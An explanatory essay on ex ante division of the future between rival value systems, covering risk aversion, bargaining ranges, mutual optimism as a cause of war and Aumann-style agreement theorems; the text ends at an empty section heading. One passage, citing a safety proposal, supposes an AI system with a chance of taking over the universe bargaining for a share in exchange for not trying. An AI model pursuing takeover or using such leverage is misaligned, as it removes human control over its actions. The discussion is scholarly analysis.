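# Disagreement over which values will prevail as an obstacle to dividing the future in advance

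## Dividing the future before anyone knows who will prevail

An ex ante division of the future is an agreement between rivals on how to share future resources, made before anyone knows which of them would otherwise end up with nearly everything. The rivals might be states, companies or movements. Most generally, they are value systems, meaning views about what is worth having, together with the people or agents who act on them. Agreeing early makes sense for much the same reason as insuring a house. The owner and the insurer can both gain by signing a contract before lightning strikes, but the insurer has no reason to sign afterwards. Similarly, two rivals who might each lose everything can both gain by giving up a chance of total victory for a share they can count on, but a rival that has already won has little reason to offer a share.

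Most writing on this idea concerns advanced AI, because some authors think that whoever first controls a sufficiently capable system could then control everything else. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, with the winner imposing its values everywhere. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wildlife habitat. Tomasik assigned each side a value of 100 for winning and 0 for losing, and gave each an even chance. The expected value of fighting on, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is then 50 for each side.

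If the two sides settle, the welfarists get rid of 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects on which no large animal depends. They keep some of everything for diversity, and they add robot animals and simulated wildlife that do not suffer. Tomasik guessed that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then have a certain 60 instead of an average of 50. The numbers are invented, and perhaps few ecologists would be so easily pleased, but any settlement worth more than 50 to both sides is better for them than the race.

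Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains similar advice. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought it good to start collaborating early, while the parties don't know who will benefit more, but also hard, because few people recognise at that stage that the project matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the idea to the United States and China. Each could bind itself in advance to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. Both should want this, the argument goes, because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them. Both options give the same amount on average, so the argument depends entirely on the parties' attitude to risk. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements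 Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, works out what that attitude is worth.

### What it means to prevail

Forethought's example involves a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the side holding it could take all future resources. Here, "prevailing" means gaining control of nearly all future resources if the rivals make no deal. This depends only on power, so a value system can prevail without being true or popular, or persuading anyone on the other side. Tomasik suggested that each side's chance depends roughly on its financial, political, cultural and technological resources, and on its potential to grow. The stronger side can therefore hold out for more. Tomasik conceded that such bargains amount to "might makes right" and saw no way around it.

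The definition simplifies by assuming that exactly one side prevails without a deal, and that both sides know this. It therefore excludes stalemate, mutual ruin and a third party who beats them both.

### What the gamble is worth

In Forethought's version, the rivals A and B are the United States and China, and each starts with 10 units of resources. If they make no deal, the one that prevails will control 10,000 units and the other will fall to 1. Both sides agree, for now, that they are equally likely to win this no-deal gamble.

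The gamble averages about 5,000 units, but this is the right measure only for a party that values its ten-thousandth unit as much as its second. Most people don't value money that way, and Forethought assumes that A and B don't value resources that way either. It gives both a logarithmic utility function, where utility is a number for how much a party values a result. The utility of r units is log₁₀(r), so 1 unit has utility 0, 10 units have utility 1, 100 units have utility 2, and 10,000 units have utility 4. Each tenfold increase adds the same utility, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as great an improvement as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

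A party with such a function is risk-averse: it values each further unit less, and so it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. To find what the gamble is worth to it, one takes the average of the utilities and not of the units. The result is the expected utility:

½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

A guaranteed 100 units also has a utility of 2, so 100 units is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a party values exactly as much as taking its chances. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

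The eventual winner gets 5,000 units instead of 10,000 and may well regret having signed. But its utility drops only from 4 to about 3.7, while the eventual loser's rises from 0 to about 3.7. A party that does not know which it will be should readily accept the deal.

### The bargaining range at agreed odds

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to the no-deal gamble, given their own beliefs. At even odds, A and B will each accept anything over 100 units. If they have 10,000 units to divide, A's share can therefore be anywhere between 1% and 99%. After each receives its minimum, the two can bargain over the remaining 9,800 units, which Forethought calls the surplus.

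For other odds, let p be the chance that A prevails and 1 − p the chance that B does. A's expected utility from the gamble is 4p, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units. B's certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − p)) units. The shares for A that both sides will accept range from A's certainty equivalent to the total minus B's.

| Agreed chance that A prevails | Least A accepts (units) | Least B accepts (units) | A's share can run from | Surplus (units) |
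|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 1% to 99% | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 6% to 99.8% | 9,353 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 16% to 99.9% | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 40% to 99.97% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 63% to 99.98% | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 91% to 99.99% | 879 |

Both sides can accept some division at any odds short of near-certainty. An even split is acceptable to both as long as A's chance of prevailing is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the favourite wants more than half. The underdog's minimum is tiny whatever the odds, because it expects to be left with only 1 unit otherwise.

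Tomasik discussed several rules for choosing a point within this range, including one proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, they would need at least 80 and 20 respectively to accept a deal. With one plausible curve of possible compromises, Nash's rule gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

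The 9,800 figure depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Suppose instead that A and B are less risk-averse and their utility is the square root of their resources, a function that Forethought uses in another of its examples. At even odds, the certainty equivalent rises from 100 units to about 2,550, and A's share can range only from about 26% to 74%. If both are risk-neutral, caring only about the average, each values the gamble at about 5,000 units. The only division both would accept is then an even split, and neither side gains anything by agreeing to it.

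Tomasik described an agent who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Such an agent would rather have a 50% chance of getting all the matter within reach than a guarantee of half of it. If A and B both valued resources this way, each would want about 7,070 units to give up a 50% chance of all 10,000, so no division could satisfy both. Tomasik thought such agents were rare.

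A deal is possible even if only one side is risk-averse. If A is risk-neutral and B has logarithmic utility, A needs a little over 5,000 units and B needs 100, so both would accept any split that gives A between just over 50% and 99%. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) bases a safety proposal on the same difference. A risk-neutral AI system with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it in exchange for not trying, while a risk-averse one would accept much less.

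### Insurance and trade

So far all the gain has come from insurance. A and B would do better to divide the resources even if they wanted exactly the same ones for mutually exclusive uses, because each cares more about avoiding being left with only 1 unit than about getting the last 5,000.

Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists gain in a different way, through trade. Each side gives up what it values less in return for what it values more, and neither needs to be averse to risk. Their compromise works because the welfarists remove the animals that matter least to the ecologists. Had they removed 60% of the animals at random, the ecologists might have kept about 40% of what they value, and the deal would have fallen through. Tomasik also gave an example with risk-neutral parties, in which one value system wants to fill the cosmos with flourishing minds and the other with paperclips. Each can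 be treated as already owning a fraction of the cosmos equal to its chance of winning. The paperclip makers need planets with iron and carbon, and the others need stars to power their simulations, so they swap. If the first side wanted staples instead of flourishing minds, the two would compete for the same materials and the gain would disappear, because to a risk-neutral side a sure two thirds of everything would be worth the same as a two-thirds chance of it.

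People with different moral views could sometimes gain a lot from trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines a majority with fairly ordinary moral views and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly all they want. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a society whose members have both. But having similar values does not guarantee gains from trade. Two groups that both value worship but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

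Which source of gain matters more depends on what A and B are like. The gain from insurance depends on risk aversion, which is plausible for countries and individuals but less clear for value systems, at least at the scale of galaxies. Tomasik was optimistic, pointing out that many egoists would be content with one immortal copy of themselves, and that people who care about the survival of humanity would need very few resources to get what they want. Forethought, however, argues that very rich people will spend mostly on whichever of their preferences fade most slowly as they get more, and some preferences, including selfish ones, may not fade at all. *Superintelligence 28* similarly notes that returns to resources may diminish less in future, for instance if resources can buy more time. If so, insurance will be worth much less than the example implies. Trade will not necessarily make up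 for it, since A and B have little to exchange if each wants as much as possible of its own very particular thing.

The running example still uses the logarithm because it gives a simple case with huge gains. Any obstacle that can prevent a deal even there deserves to be taken seriously.

### The assumption of agreed odds

Every figure in the table above depends on a single number, p, which both sides accept. Forethought states that its two powers "both agree on the chance either side has", and none of the deals it discusses depends on disagreement about the odds. If p_A is A's estimate of the probability that A will prevail, and p_B is B's estimate of the probability that B will prevail, the assumption is that p_A + p_B = 1.

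It is a strong assumption that both sides agree on their chances. When A's chance is 90%, B settles for 3 units out of 10,000 only because B itself believes that it will probably lose, and risk aversion does not produce that belief. The two sides may know different things about their own strength, and people who have devoted themselves to a cause sometimes misjudge its prospects. Each side works out its minimum from its own estimate, so if p_A and p_B add up to more than one, the two minimums may total more than 10,000 units.

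## How mutual optimism narrows or closes the bargaining range

Political scientists have for decades studied rivals who disagree about their chances, mostly to explain why wars begin. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, explain the reasoning. A state can always fight, so it won't accept less in a negotiation than it expects to gain by fighting. If both sides expect to gain a lot, there may be no terms that satisfy both. Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, argued similarly that a war continues unless both sides believe a settlement would leave them better off.

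### Estimates that add up to more than one

Writers on war call this disagreement mutual optimism, but they don't all define it the same way. Some require both sides to think they will probably win. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, treat that as a special case of a broader condition, that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one (p_A + p_B > 1).

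The broader condition, that the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%, is much easier to meet. If A puts its chance of prevailing at 70% and B puts its own at 40%, B expects to lose, but the estimates still add up to 110%. Fey and Ramsay (2007) likewise noted in *Mutual Optimism and War* that the two sides need not both think themselves likelier to win. Their estimates need only conflict with the fact that the true chances add up to 100%. With just two parties, at least one must put its chance above 50% for the sum to exceed 100%.

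According to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Their estimated chances of winning added up to nearly 1.5, even though only Russia expected to win. Russia saw no need to concede much to a country it considered weaker, and Japan chose war after Russia offered no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria in the proposals they exchanged in 1903.

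Rivals can also misjudge the odds badly without being mutually optimistic. If A and B are equally strong, but A puts its chance of prevailing at 80% and B puts its own at 20%, the estimates add up to 100%. The two can still agree on a division, though B will probably get a worse deal than it could have had. Whether a deal is possible depends on what the two sides believe about their chances, even if those beliefs are wrong.

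### How costs keep a deal possible

Mutual optimism does not always prevent a deal, because both sides usually lose something by fighting. Fearon built his article around the point that, whatever the result of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that result beforehand and keeping what the fighting destroyed. He therefore asks why they so often fail to agree. Showing that each side had something to gain from war doesn't answer this, since each might have gained more from a bargain.

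Fearon illustrated this with two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that leaves each of them more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and will accept nothing less, so they would need $160 between them. An even split becomes unacceptable to both once each puts their own chance of winning above 70%.

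The general condition is easy to derive for risk-neutral parties, who value resources linearly. Let total victory be worth 1 to each side and defeat 0, and let c_A and c_B be what the contest costs A and B on the same scale. By its own estimate, A values the contest at p_A − c_A, so it accepts a share x only if

x ≥ p_A − c_A

B gets the remaining 1 − x and values the contest at p_B − c_B, so it accepts only if

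x ≤ 1 − p_B + c_B

Some x satisfies both conditions only if A's minimum is no greater than the most that B will let A have. Rearranging gives

p_A + p_B ≤ 1 + c_A + c_B

The estimates can therefore exceed one by as much as the two sides' combined costs. Suppose A and B each put their own chance at 60%, and the contest would cost each of them 5% of the value of winning. With 10,000 units at stake, each demands 6,000 less 500, or 5,500. Together they want 11,000, and there is no bargaining range. If the contest costs each side 10%, each demands 5,000 and exactly one division is left, the even split. (These figures ignore the single unit that the loser keeps, which hardly matters to a party with linear values.)

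Mutual optimism is thus much more common than a closed bargaining range, at least when the costs of fighting are substantial. In one of Fey and Ramsay's 2016 examples, each country knows its own strength but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Fighting costs each side a tenth of the prize. The countries' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one whenever their strengths do, which is true of half of all possible pairs. No peaceful division satisfies both countries if the estimates add up to more than 1.2, but that happens only when the strengths total more than 1.8, which is true of 2% of pairs.

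Costs may also grow with the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. A party with linear values then values the contest at p(1 − d), and an acceptable division exists as long as p_A + p_B ≤ 1/(1 − d). The estimates can total 1.25 if the contest destroys a fifth of the resources, and 2 if it destroys half. In the latter case, even two sides that are both certain of victory could accept an equal split.

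A closed range does not always mean war. Slantchev and Tarar point out that optimism explains why neither side will offer terms the other would accept, but does not by itself explain why fighting starts. In their model, states satisfied with what they already have stay at peace. A and B don't have that option. If they make no deal, one of them will prevail, so they end up with that gamble by default.

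### How much optimism risk aversion can absorb

In the running example, A and B pay no cost for the contest itself. The risk of ending up with 1 unit is enough to make them want a deal, and it gives them a good deal of room for disagreement. With logarithmic utility, A's certainty equivalent is now 10^(4p_A) units and B's is 10^(4p_B), each calculated from that side's own estimate. A division exists as long as

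10^(4p_A) + 10^(4p_B) ≤ 10,000

If both sides are equally optimistic, an even split remains acceptable until 10^(4p) reaches 5,000, at p of about 0.92. Beyond that point, each side believes it is the overwhelming favourite and demands more than half, so no division is acceptable to both. If they agreed on the odds, the favourite would start to demand more than half at the same point, but the underdog could still accept less.

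With square-root utility, a party's certainty equivalent is (1 + 99p)² units, and the limit falls to about 0.70. With linear utility and no costs, the limit falls to 0.50, so any mutual optimism closes the range. The table gives the surplus, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives its minimum. The surplus is negative when the two minimums add up to more than 10,000 units.

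| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Surplus, logarithmic utility | Surplus, square-root utility | Surplus, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9,920 | 6,703 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 9,800 | 4,900 | 0 |
| 60% | 9,498 | 2,704 | −2,000 |
| 70% | 8,738 | 116 | −4,000 |
| 80% | 6,830 | −2,864 | −6,000 |
| 90% | 2,038 | −6,236 | −8,000 |
| 95% | −2,619 | −8,069 | −9,000 |

With logarithmic utility, if each party puts its chance of prevailing at 60%, this reduces their surplus of 9,800 units by only about 300. Even at 80% each, A's share can be anywhere from 16% to 84%. A disagreement like the one between Russia and Japan would also leave plenty of room. If A puts its chance at 95% and B puts its own at 50%, A needs 6,310 units and B needs 100. With the same estimates but linear values, the two parties would together demand 14,500 units, which is more than there is to divide.

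The bargaining range closes at a lower combined estimate when one side is nearly certain it will prevail. If A puts its chance at 99%, it demands 9,120 units, and B will accept the rest only if it puts its own chance below about 74%. The range therefore closes when the two estimates add up to about 1.73, compared with 1.85 when both sides are equally optimistic.

### Value systems that want as much as possible

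Disagreement about the odds is most likely to prevent a deal when each party wants as many resources as it can get. Two governments that mainly fear losing everything could be very overconfident about winning and still sign an agreement. But groups that each want to fill the universe with their own kind of flourishing might fail to agree because their estimates of the odds differ by a few percentage points.

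Few people today hold views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources, but that may change. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people who reflect with the help of superintelligent AI may become more likely to adopt such views. It adds that satisfying people could take few resources if they bargain early, while they still care most about goods that they soon have enough of. If so, this is another reason to divide the future early, since the same overconfidence would do more damage later.

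The costs of conflict may not do much to keep the bargaining range open for these value systems either. Fearon noted that his cost terms measure the cost of war relative to what each side could gain from it, so the same war has a higher cost term when the stakes are a border province than when they are a continent. For a value system that cares linearly about galaxies, almost any cost on Earth would be tiny next to the prize, and the range would close once p_A + p_B rose slightly above one. The exception is a contest that might ruin the prize itself. If both sides thought it had a one in five chance of wiping out everything they cared about, the range would stay open until their estimates of prevailing, assuming the prize survived, totalled 1.25, however large the universe is.

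Trade can also widen the bargaining range. In Tomasik's example, the compromise between deep ecologists and animal welfarists is worth 60 out of a possible 100 to each side. Even without risk aversion, both should accept it as long as neither puts its chance of outright victory above 60%. But value systems that each want as much as possible of one very particular thing have little to trade.

Increasing returns make agreement harder still. If A and B are both like Tomasik's agent, who values a happy brain by the square of its size, a chance p of prevailing is worth 10,000 × √p units to each, and a division exists only if √p_A + √p_B ≤ 1. When the two agree on the odds, this condition fails unless one side is certain to win, so mutual optimism is hardly the main obstacle for such agents. For an even split to work, both would have to put their own chance at 25% or less, or, at agreed even odds,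 the contest itself would have to inflict losses on each side of at least a quarter of what total victory is worth to it.

### Disagreement about what the contest will cost

According to Slantchev and Tarar, rivals can be too hopeful about more than their odds of winning, including the losses victory would require, how long the war will last, how allies will behave, and how long the economy and population can keep up the effort.

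For parties with linear values, underrating one's own costs has the same effect as overrating one's chances. A's minimum demand is p_A − c_A, its estimated chance of winning minus its expected costs as a share of the prize. A therefore raises its demand by 5% of the prize whether it adds five percentage points to its chance or subtracts 5% of the prize from its expected costs. However, optimism about costs cannot close the range by itself. Suppose A and B agree on even odds and each would really lose 10% of the prize by fighting. If they know this, A's share can be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If both expect to lose nothing by fighting, the range shrinks to the even split but does not vanish. It would vanish only if they were also optimistic about winning, or expected fighting itself to benefit them.

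For risk-averse parties, how they picture defeat may matter more than how they rate their chances of winning. The 0.92 limit assumes that each side expects to keep only 1 unit if it loses. Suppose instead that each expects 10,000 units in victory and 1,000 in defeat, perhaps because it trusts the other to be merciful. With logarithmic utility, each side's minimum at even odds rises from 100 units to about 3,160, and an even split fails once both put their chances above 70%. Two rivals could therefore agree on who is stronger, or disagree only moderately, and still find it hard to settle because neither thinks losing would be so bad.

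A's belief about B's costs of war affects how much A asks for but not the least A will accept, so it cannot close the bargaining range. Fearon used this point to correct Blainey, who thought that states that agree about their relative strength are very unlikely to fight. A may know the odds exactly and still ask for too much because it wrongly believes that B cannot bear the cost of a war. In that case, the two sides fail to agree even though divisions acceptable to both exist.

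Similar disagreements can block much smaller deals. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2008 that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate both cut some of the spending that offsets the other's and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik suggested that this might not happen because each side believes, or wants to seem to believe, that its own dollars achieve more than its opponent's. If each thinks its dollar offsets $1.20 of the other side's spending, no rate of exchange will seem fair to both. They could still agree if they cared enough about the shared cause, since the money it receives is a gain from agreement, like the costs that rivals avoid by not fighting.

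### More than two parties

With more parties, the condition for linear values has the same form. A division acceptable to all of them exists only if their estimates add up to no more than one plus the sum of their costs. If ten parties each put their values' chance of prevailing at 15%, their estimates total 1.5. If the contest costs them nothing, each wants 1,500 of the 10,000 units, for a total of 15,000.

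None of the ten thinks it is likely to win. If they are in fact equally strong, each has overrated its chance by only five percentage points. Two equally matched parties who made the same error would together ask for 1,000 units too many, whereas ten ask for 5,000 too many. Small errors by each party can therefore add up to a large shortfall. Costs of 5% of the prize for each party would exactly cover this shortfall, leaving an equal division as the only possibility.

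Risk aversion still widens the bargaining range a great deal. If utility is logarithmic and each loser gets 1 unit, a 15% chance of prevailing is worth only about 4 units, so about 40 units in total would give all ten parties their minimum. Each party would accept an equal tenth until it put its own chance of prevailing at 75%. That limit falls to about 31% with square-root utility and to 10% with linear utility, which leaves no room for optimism.

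Bargaining may also fail among three or more parties who agree about everything. Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, argues that a bargain all sides prefer to war is guaranteed to exist only when there are exactly two sides. In Gallop's three-player model, war can occur without private information or commitment problems. In the three-player model of Krainin (2014), in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, the threat of war shapes alliances, but complete information always prevents war. Coalitions could make an agreed division unstable. For example, if any two of three parties could join forces and take everything from the third at no cost, some pair could always do better by breaking the agreement. So the number of parties matters apart from their optimism, though how much depends on who can combine against whom.

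### Mutual pessimism

If p_A + p_B is less than one, the two sides are together too pessimistic about winning, and the bargaining range widens. When parties with linear values and no contest costs agree on the odds, they can usually accept only one division. But if each puts its own chance of winning at 40%, each will settle for 4,000 of the 10,000 units, and A's share can be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Their pessimism creates 2,000 units of surplus that they could not have gained through insurance or trade.

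Rivals who underrate themselves have a wider bargaining range than rivals who judge accurately, so a peacemaker might prefer them. But a wide range only makes a deal possible. Fey and Ramsay (2016) show that bargaining can break down even between countries that are almost completely pessimistic, because a slightly stronger country may risk war by making a demanding offer to reveal its strength.

### Other reasons why rivals fail to agree

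Fearon's list of explanations for war helps distinguish mutual optimism from other causes of bargaining failure that are easily mistaken for it. He put aside wars caused by irrational leaders, and wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He then rejected several standard explanations that assume rational leaders, including that no world government prevents war, that both sides expected to gain from fighting, and that one side feared a rising rival. None of these explains why the two sides failed to find a bargain they both preferred to war.

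Fearon thought three explanations survive this test. Leaders may have private information about their strength or determination and a motive to misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit themselves to a bargain. Or the stakes may be indivisible, which he accepted in principle but found less convincing. Mutual optimism belongs with private information if the two sides disagree because they know different things, and with irrationality if they disagree because of wishful thinking. Fearon also argued that rational rivals with conflicting estimates of their chances of winning should realise that there is only one true probability, and hence that some bargain would benefit both. Scholars disagree about whether rivals would act on this.

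Indivisible stakes are perhaps the easiest to recognise. Suppose A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning, but only one can have what they are fighting over. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubted that anyone considered letting the two candidates reign in alternate years. A lottery could still have settled the matter, as it apparently has for Mafia bosses sharing out construction contracts. Powell made the general point that fighting over an indivisible prize amounts to a lottery that harms both sides, so both should prefer a harmless one with the same odds.

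The argument works only if the two sides agree on the odds of winning the contest, as Powell acknowledged. If A and B each put their own chance at 60% and the contest would cost each of them 5% of the prize, each will insist on at least a 55% chance in any lottery, and no lottery can give that to both. A lottery is therefore a useful test, because if both rivals would accept a coin toss, the obstacle is something other than mutual optimism.

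If the value systems with increasing returns agree that their odds in a contest are even, they will reject an even split, although nothing prevents them from carrying one out. They should still accept a coin toss for all 10,000 units if it saves them the resources a contest would consume. Fearon compared leaders who love risk in this way to compulsive gamblers and thought there had been few of them, possibly including Hitler.

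The test for an inability to commit is whether an enforcer whom both sides trust completely would solve the problem. Suppose A has a 40% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 70% chance next year, and both sides know it. A would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but B has no reason to believe the promise and may fight now, while it still has a 60% chance. In Powell's version of this problem, when fighting destroys a fifth of the prize and both sides care enough about the future, B attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. The two sides agree about the odds in both years, and an enforcer would solve their problem. An enforcer wouldn't help two optimists who reject every fixed share on offer, although they might accept contingent shares, which depend on who prevails.

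Powell also thought that indivisible stakes and love of risk are problems of commitment, since settling a dispute by coin toss requires the loser to honour the result. His main complaint was that scholars rely too heavily on explanations based on missing information. He cited Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years both sides usually understand each other's abilities and determination quite well, yet many keep fighting. In 1939, Britain went to war after becoming more confident about what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

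## Private information, different priors and agreeing to disagree

Suppose A and B each put their own chance of prevailing at 70%. They may know different things. A might have made a technical advance that it keeps secret, and B might have an ally that A hasn't heard about. Or they may have read the same documents but started from different priors, because A always thought that movements like A tend to spread and B thought the same of movements like B. Or one of them may have handled its evidence badly, for example by ignoring bad news.

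The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Rivals who know different things can close the gap by telling each other what they know, if each can believe the other. Rivals with different priors could share all their information and still disagree, so they may need a deal that both can accept despite the disagreement, such as one with contingent shares. A side that ignores bad news won't learn much from seeing more of it, and might do better to rely on forecasters with no stake in the result. Rivals with logarithmic utility have little need to know the cause, since they can still strike a deal when each puts its own chance of prevailing at 70%. For rivals with linear utility, a fixed division depends on whether their estimates can be brought closer together.

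Bias can be hard to tell from good reasoning. Someone who joins A's movement can probably predict that a few years among its members will make them more confident that it will win. Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities by the rules of conditional probability as evidence arrives, should never be able to foresee which way their opinion will move, because they should already have moved it. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts that people polarise predictably but argues that they can do so rationally, if some standard Bayesian assumptions are given up.

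### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with a common prior must have equal estimates of an event's probability if each updates correctly on their own evidence and their estimates are common knowledge. This holds even if their evidence is quite different. Under these conditions, B's estimate of A's chance equals A's own, so p_A + p_B = 1 and there is no mutual optimism.

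The proof starts with C, the smallest set of possibilities that A and B commonly know to contain the truth. C divides into groups, one for each thing A might have learned. Since A's estimate of the event's chance is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, say 60%. The event then has a 60% chance in C as a whole. C also divides into groups according to what B might have learned, so by the same reasoning B's estimate equals the event's chance in C, and the two estimates are the same. Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place, and published it "with some diffidence".

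In Aumann's illustration, two people start by considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

If each person had tossed the coin four times, and one had got three heads and the other three tails, their estimates would again be 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knew how many tosses the other had made, an estimate of 1/3 could come from one toss or several, so each might reasonably give more weight to their own estimate. They would have to keep exchanging revised estimates, and Aumann's result implies that they would do so until the estimates were equal.

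### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed how such a conversation proceeds in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). In their example, the world is in one of nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. To apply the example to A and B, suppose that B prevails in states 3 and 4 and A prevails in the other seven. The true state is 1, so A will prevail, but neither side knows it.

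A can tell from its evidence only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. B can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, in {5, 6, 7, 8} or is 9. A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and puts B's chance at 1/3. B knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and puts its own chance at 1/2. Since p_A is 2/3 and p_B is 1/2, the two are mutually optimistic. If their values are linear, they want about 11,667 units between them.

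They now take turns announcing B's chance.

| Speaker | Announced chance that B prevails | States that remain publicly possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1 to 6 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 to 4 |
| A | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |

A's first announcement rules out states 7, 8 and 9, because A would have said 0 in those states. B's reply of 1/2 rules out 5 and 6, because B would now have said 0 there. If A's evidence had been {4, 5, 6}, A would now know that the state was 4 and would announce that B was certain to prevail. But A repeats 1/3, so B can rule out state 4 and lowers its estimate to 1/3. Their estimates of their own chances now add up to one, and they can agree to give A two thirds of the 10,000 units.

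A and B knew each other's estimates before anyone spoke. A could tell that B's evidence was {1, 2, 3, 4}. B could tell that A's evidence was either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and that A would say 1/3 in both cases. But B did not know that A knew B's estimate, because in state 4, which B could not rule out, A would have been unsure of it. B's not knowing this was enough to let them disagree. The first two announcements gave B this knowledge, though they told neither side anything new about the state.

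Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such conversations always end in agreement if the number of states is finite. But the two sides can agree without having shared everything they know. In an example from an online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that they rolled the same number. Both say 1/6 before the rolls and 1/6 afterwards. They can learn nothing more from each other's estimates, but they could settle the question by telling each other what they rolled. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, likewise treats the accuracy of the agreed estimate as a separate question from how quickly people reach it. A and B only need to agree to have a bargaining range, but one of them could lose a large part of its share if their estimate is inaccurate.

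Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that almost any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. They might both say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4, or they might repeat two different numbers for a hundred rounds before agreeing. An observer who watches A and B disagree for years therefore can't conclude from this alone that they have different priors or that either is irrational. The exception is that if one of two such rational people announces a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately. Two rivals who are each certain of winning, like the pair in Fearon's $100 example, therefore cannot both be reasoning correctly from a common prior and true evidence.

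### How long agreement takes

Aaronson shows in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. For a gap of five percentage points, 1/ε² is 400. The bound does not depend on how much the two people know, so it is the same for two governments with vast archives as for Alice and Bob with their dice. The time needed to reach agreement therefore doesn't explain why honest, rational people disagree, though Aaronson had first suspected that it did.

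The bound also depends on how sure they want to be of reaching agreement. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with explicit constants, in which two Bayesians come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ after at most 3/(ε²δ) messages. To have a 90% chance of getting within five percentage points, A and B would need at most 12,000 messages, which is a large number but not an absurd one.

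The calculations needed to reach agreement are harder than the conversation. Aaronson described a procedure that would let people with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians, but he conceded that it was not practical. The time it takes is exponential in 1/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is 64 million for a gap of five percentage points (ε = 0.05).

Collina and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring much less than full rationality. They imagine a doctor and a machine-learning model that exchange predictions about one patient after another. Each must be calibrated in a particular sense. For instance, across all the occasions when the doctor has just predicted 40% and the model then predicts 60%, the average outcome should be 60%. Simple algorithms can achieve this, and the doctor and the model then agree about as fast as Aaronson's Bayesians, with more accurate predictions than either had at first.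 But they need either a long run of patients whose outcomes they see or, as in the older theorems, a known common prior. A and B will see only one outcome, when it is too late to bargain.

### Why two rational sides should not both want to gamble

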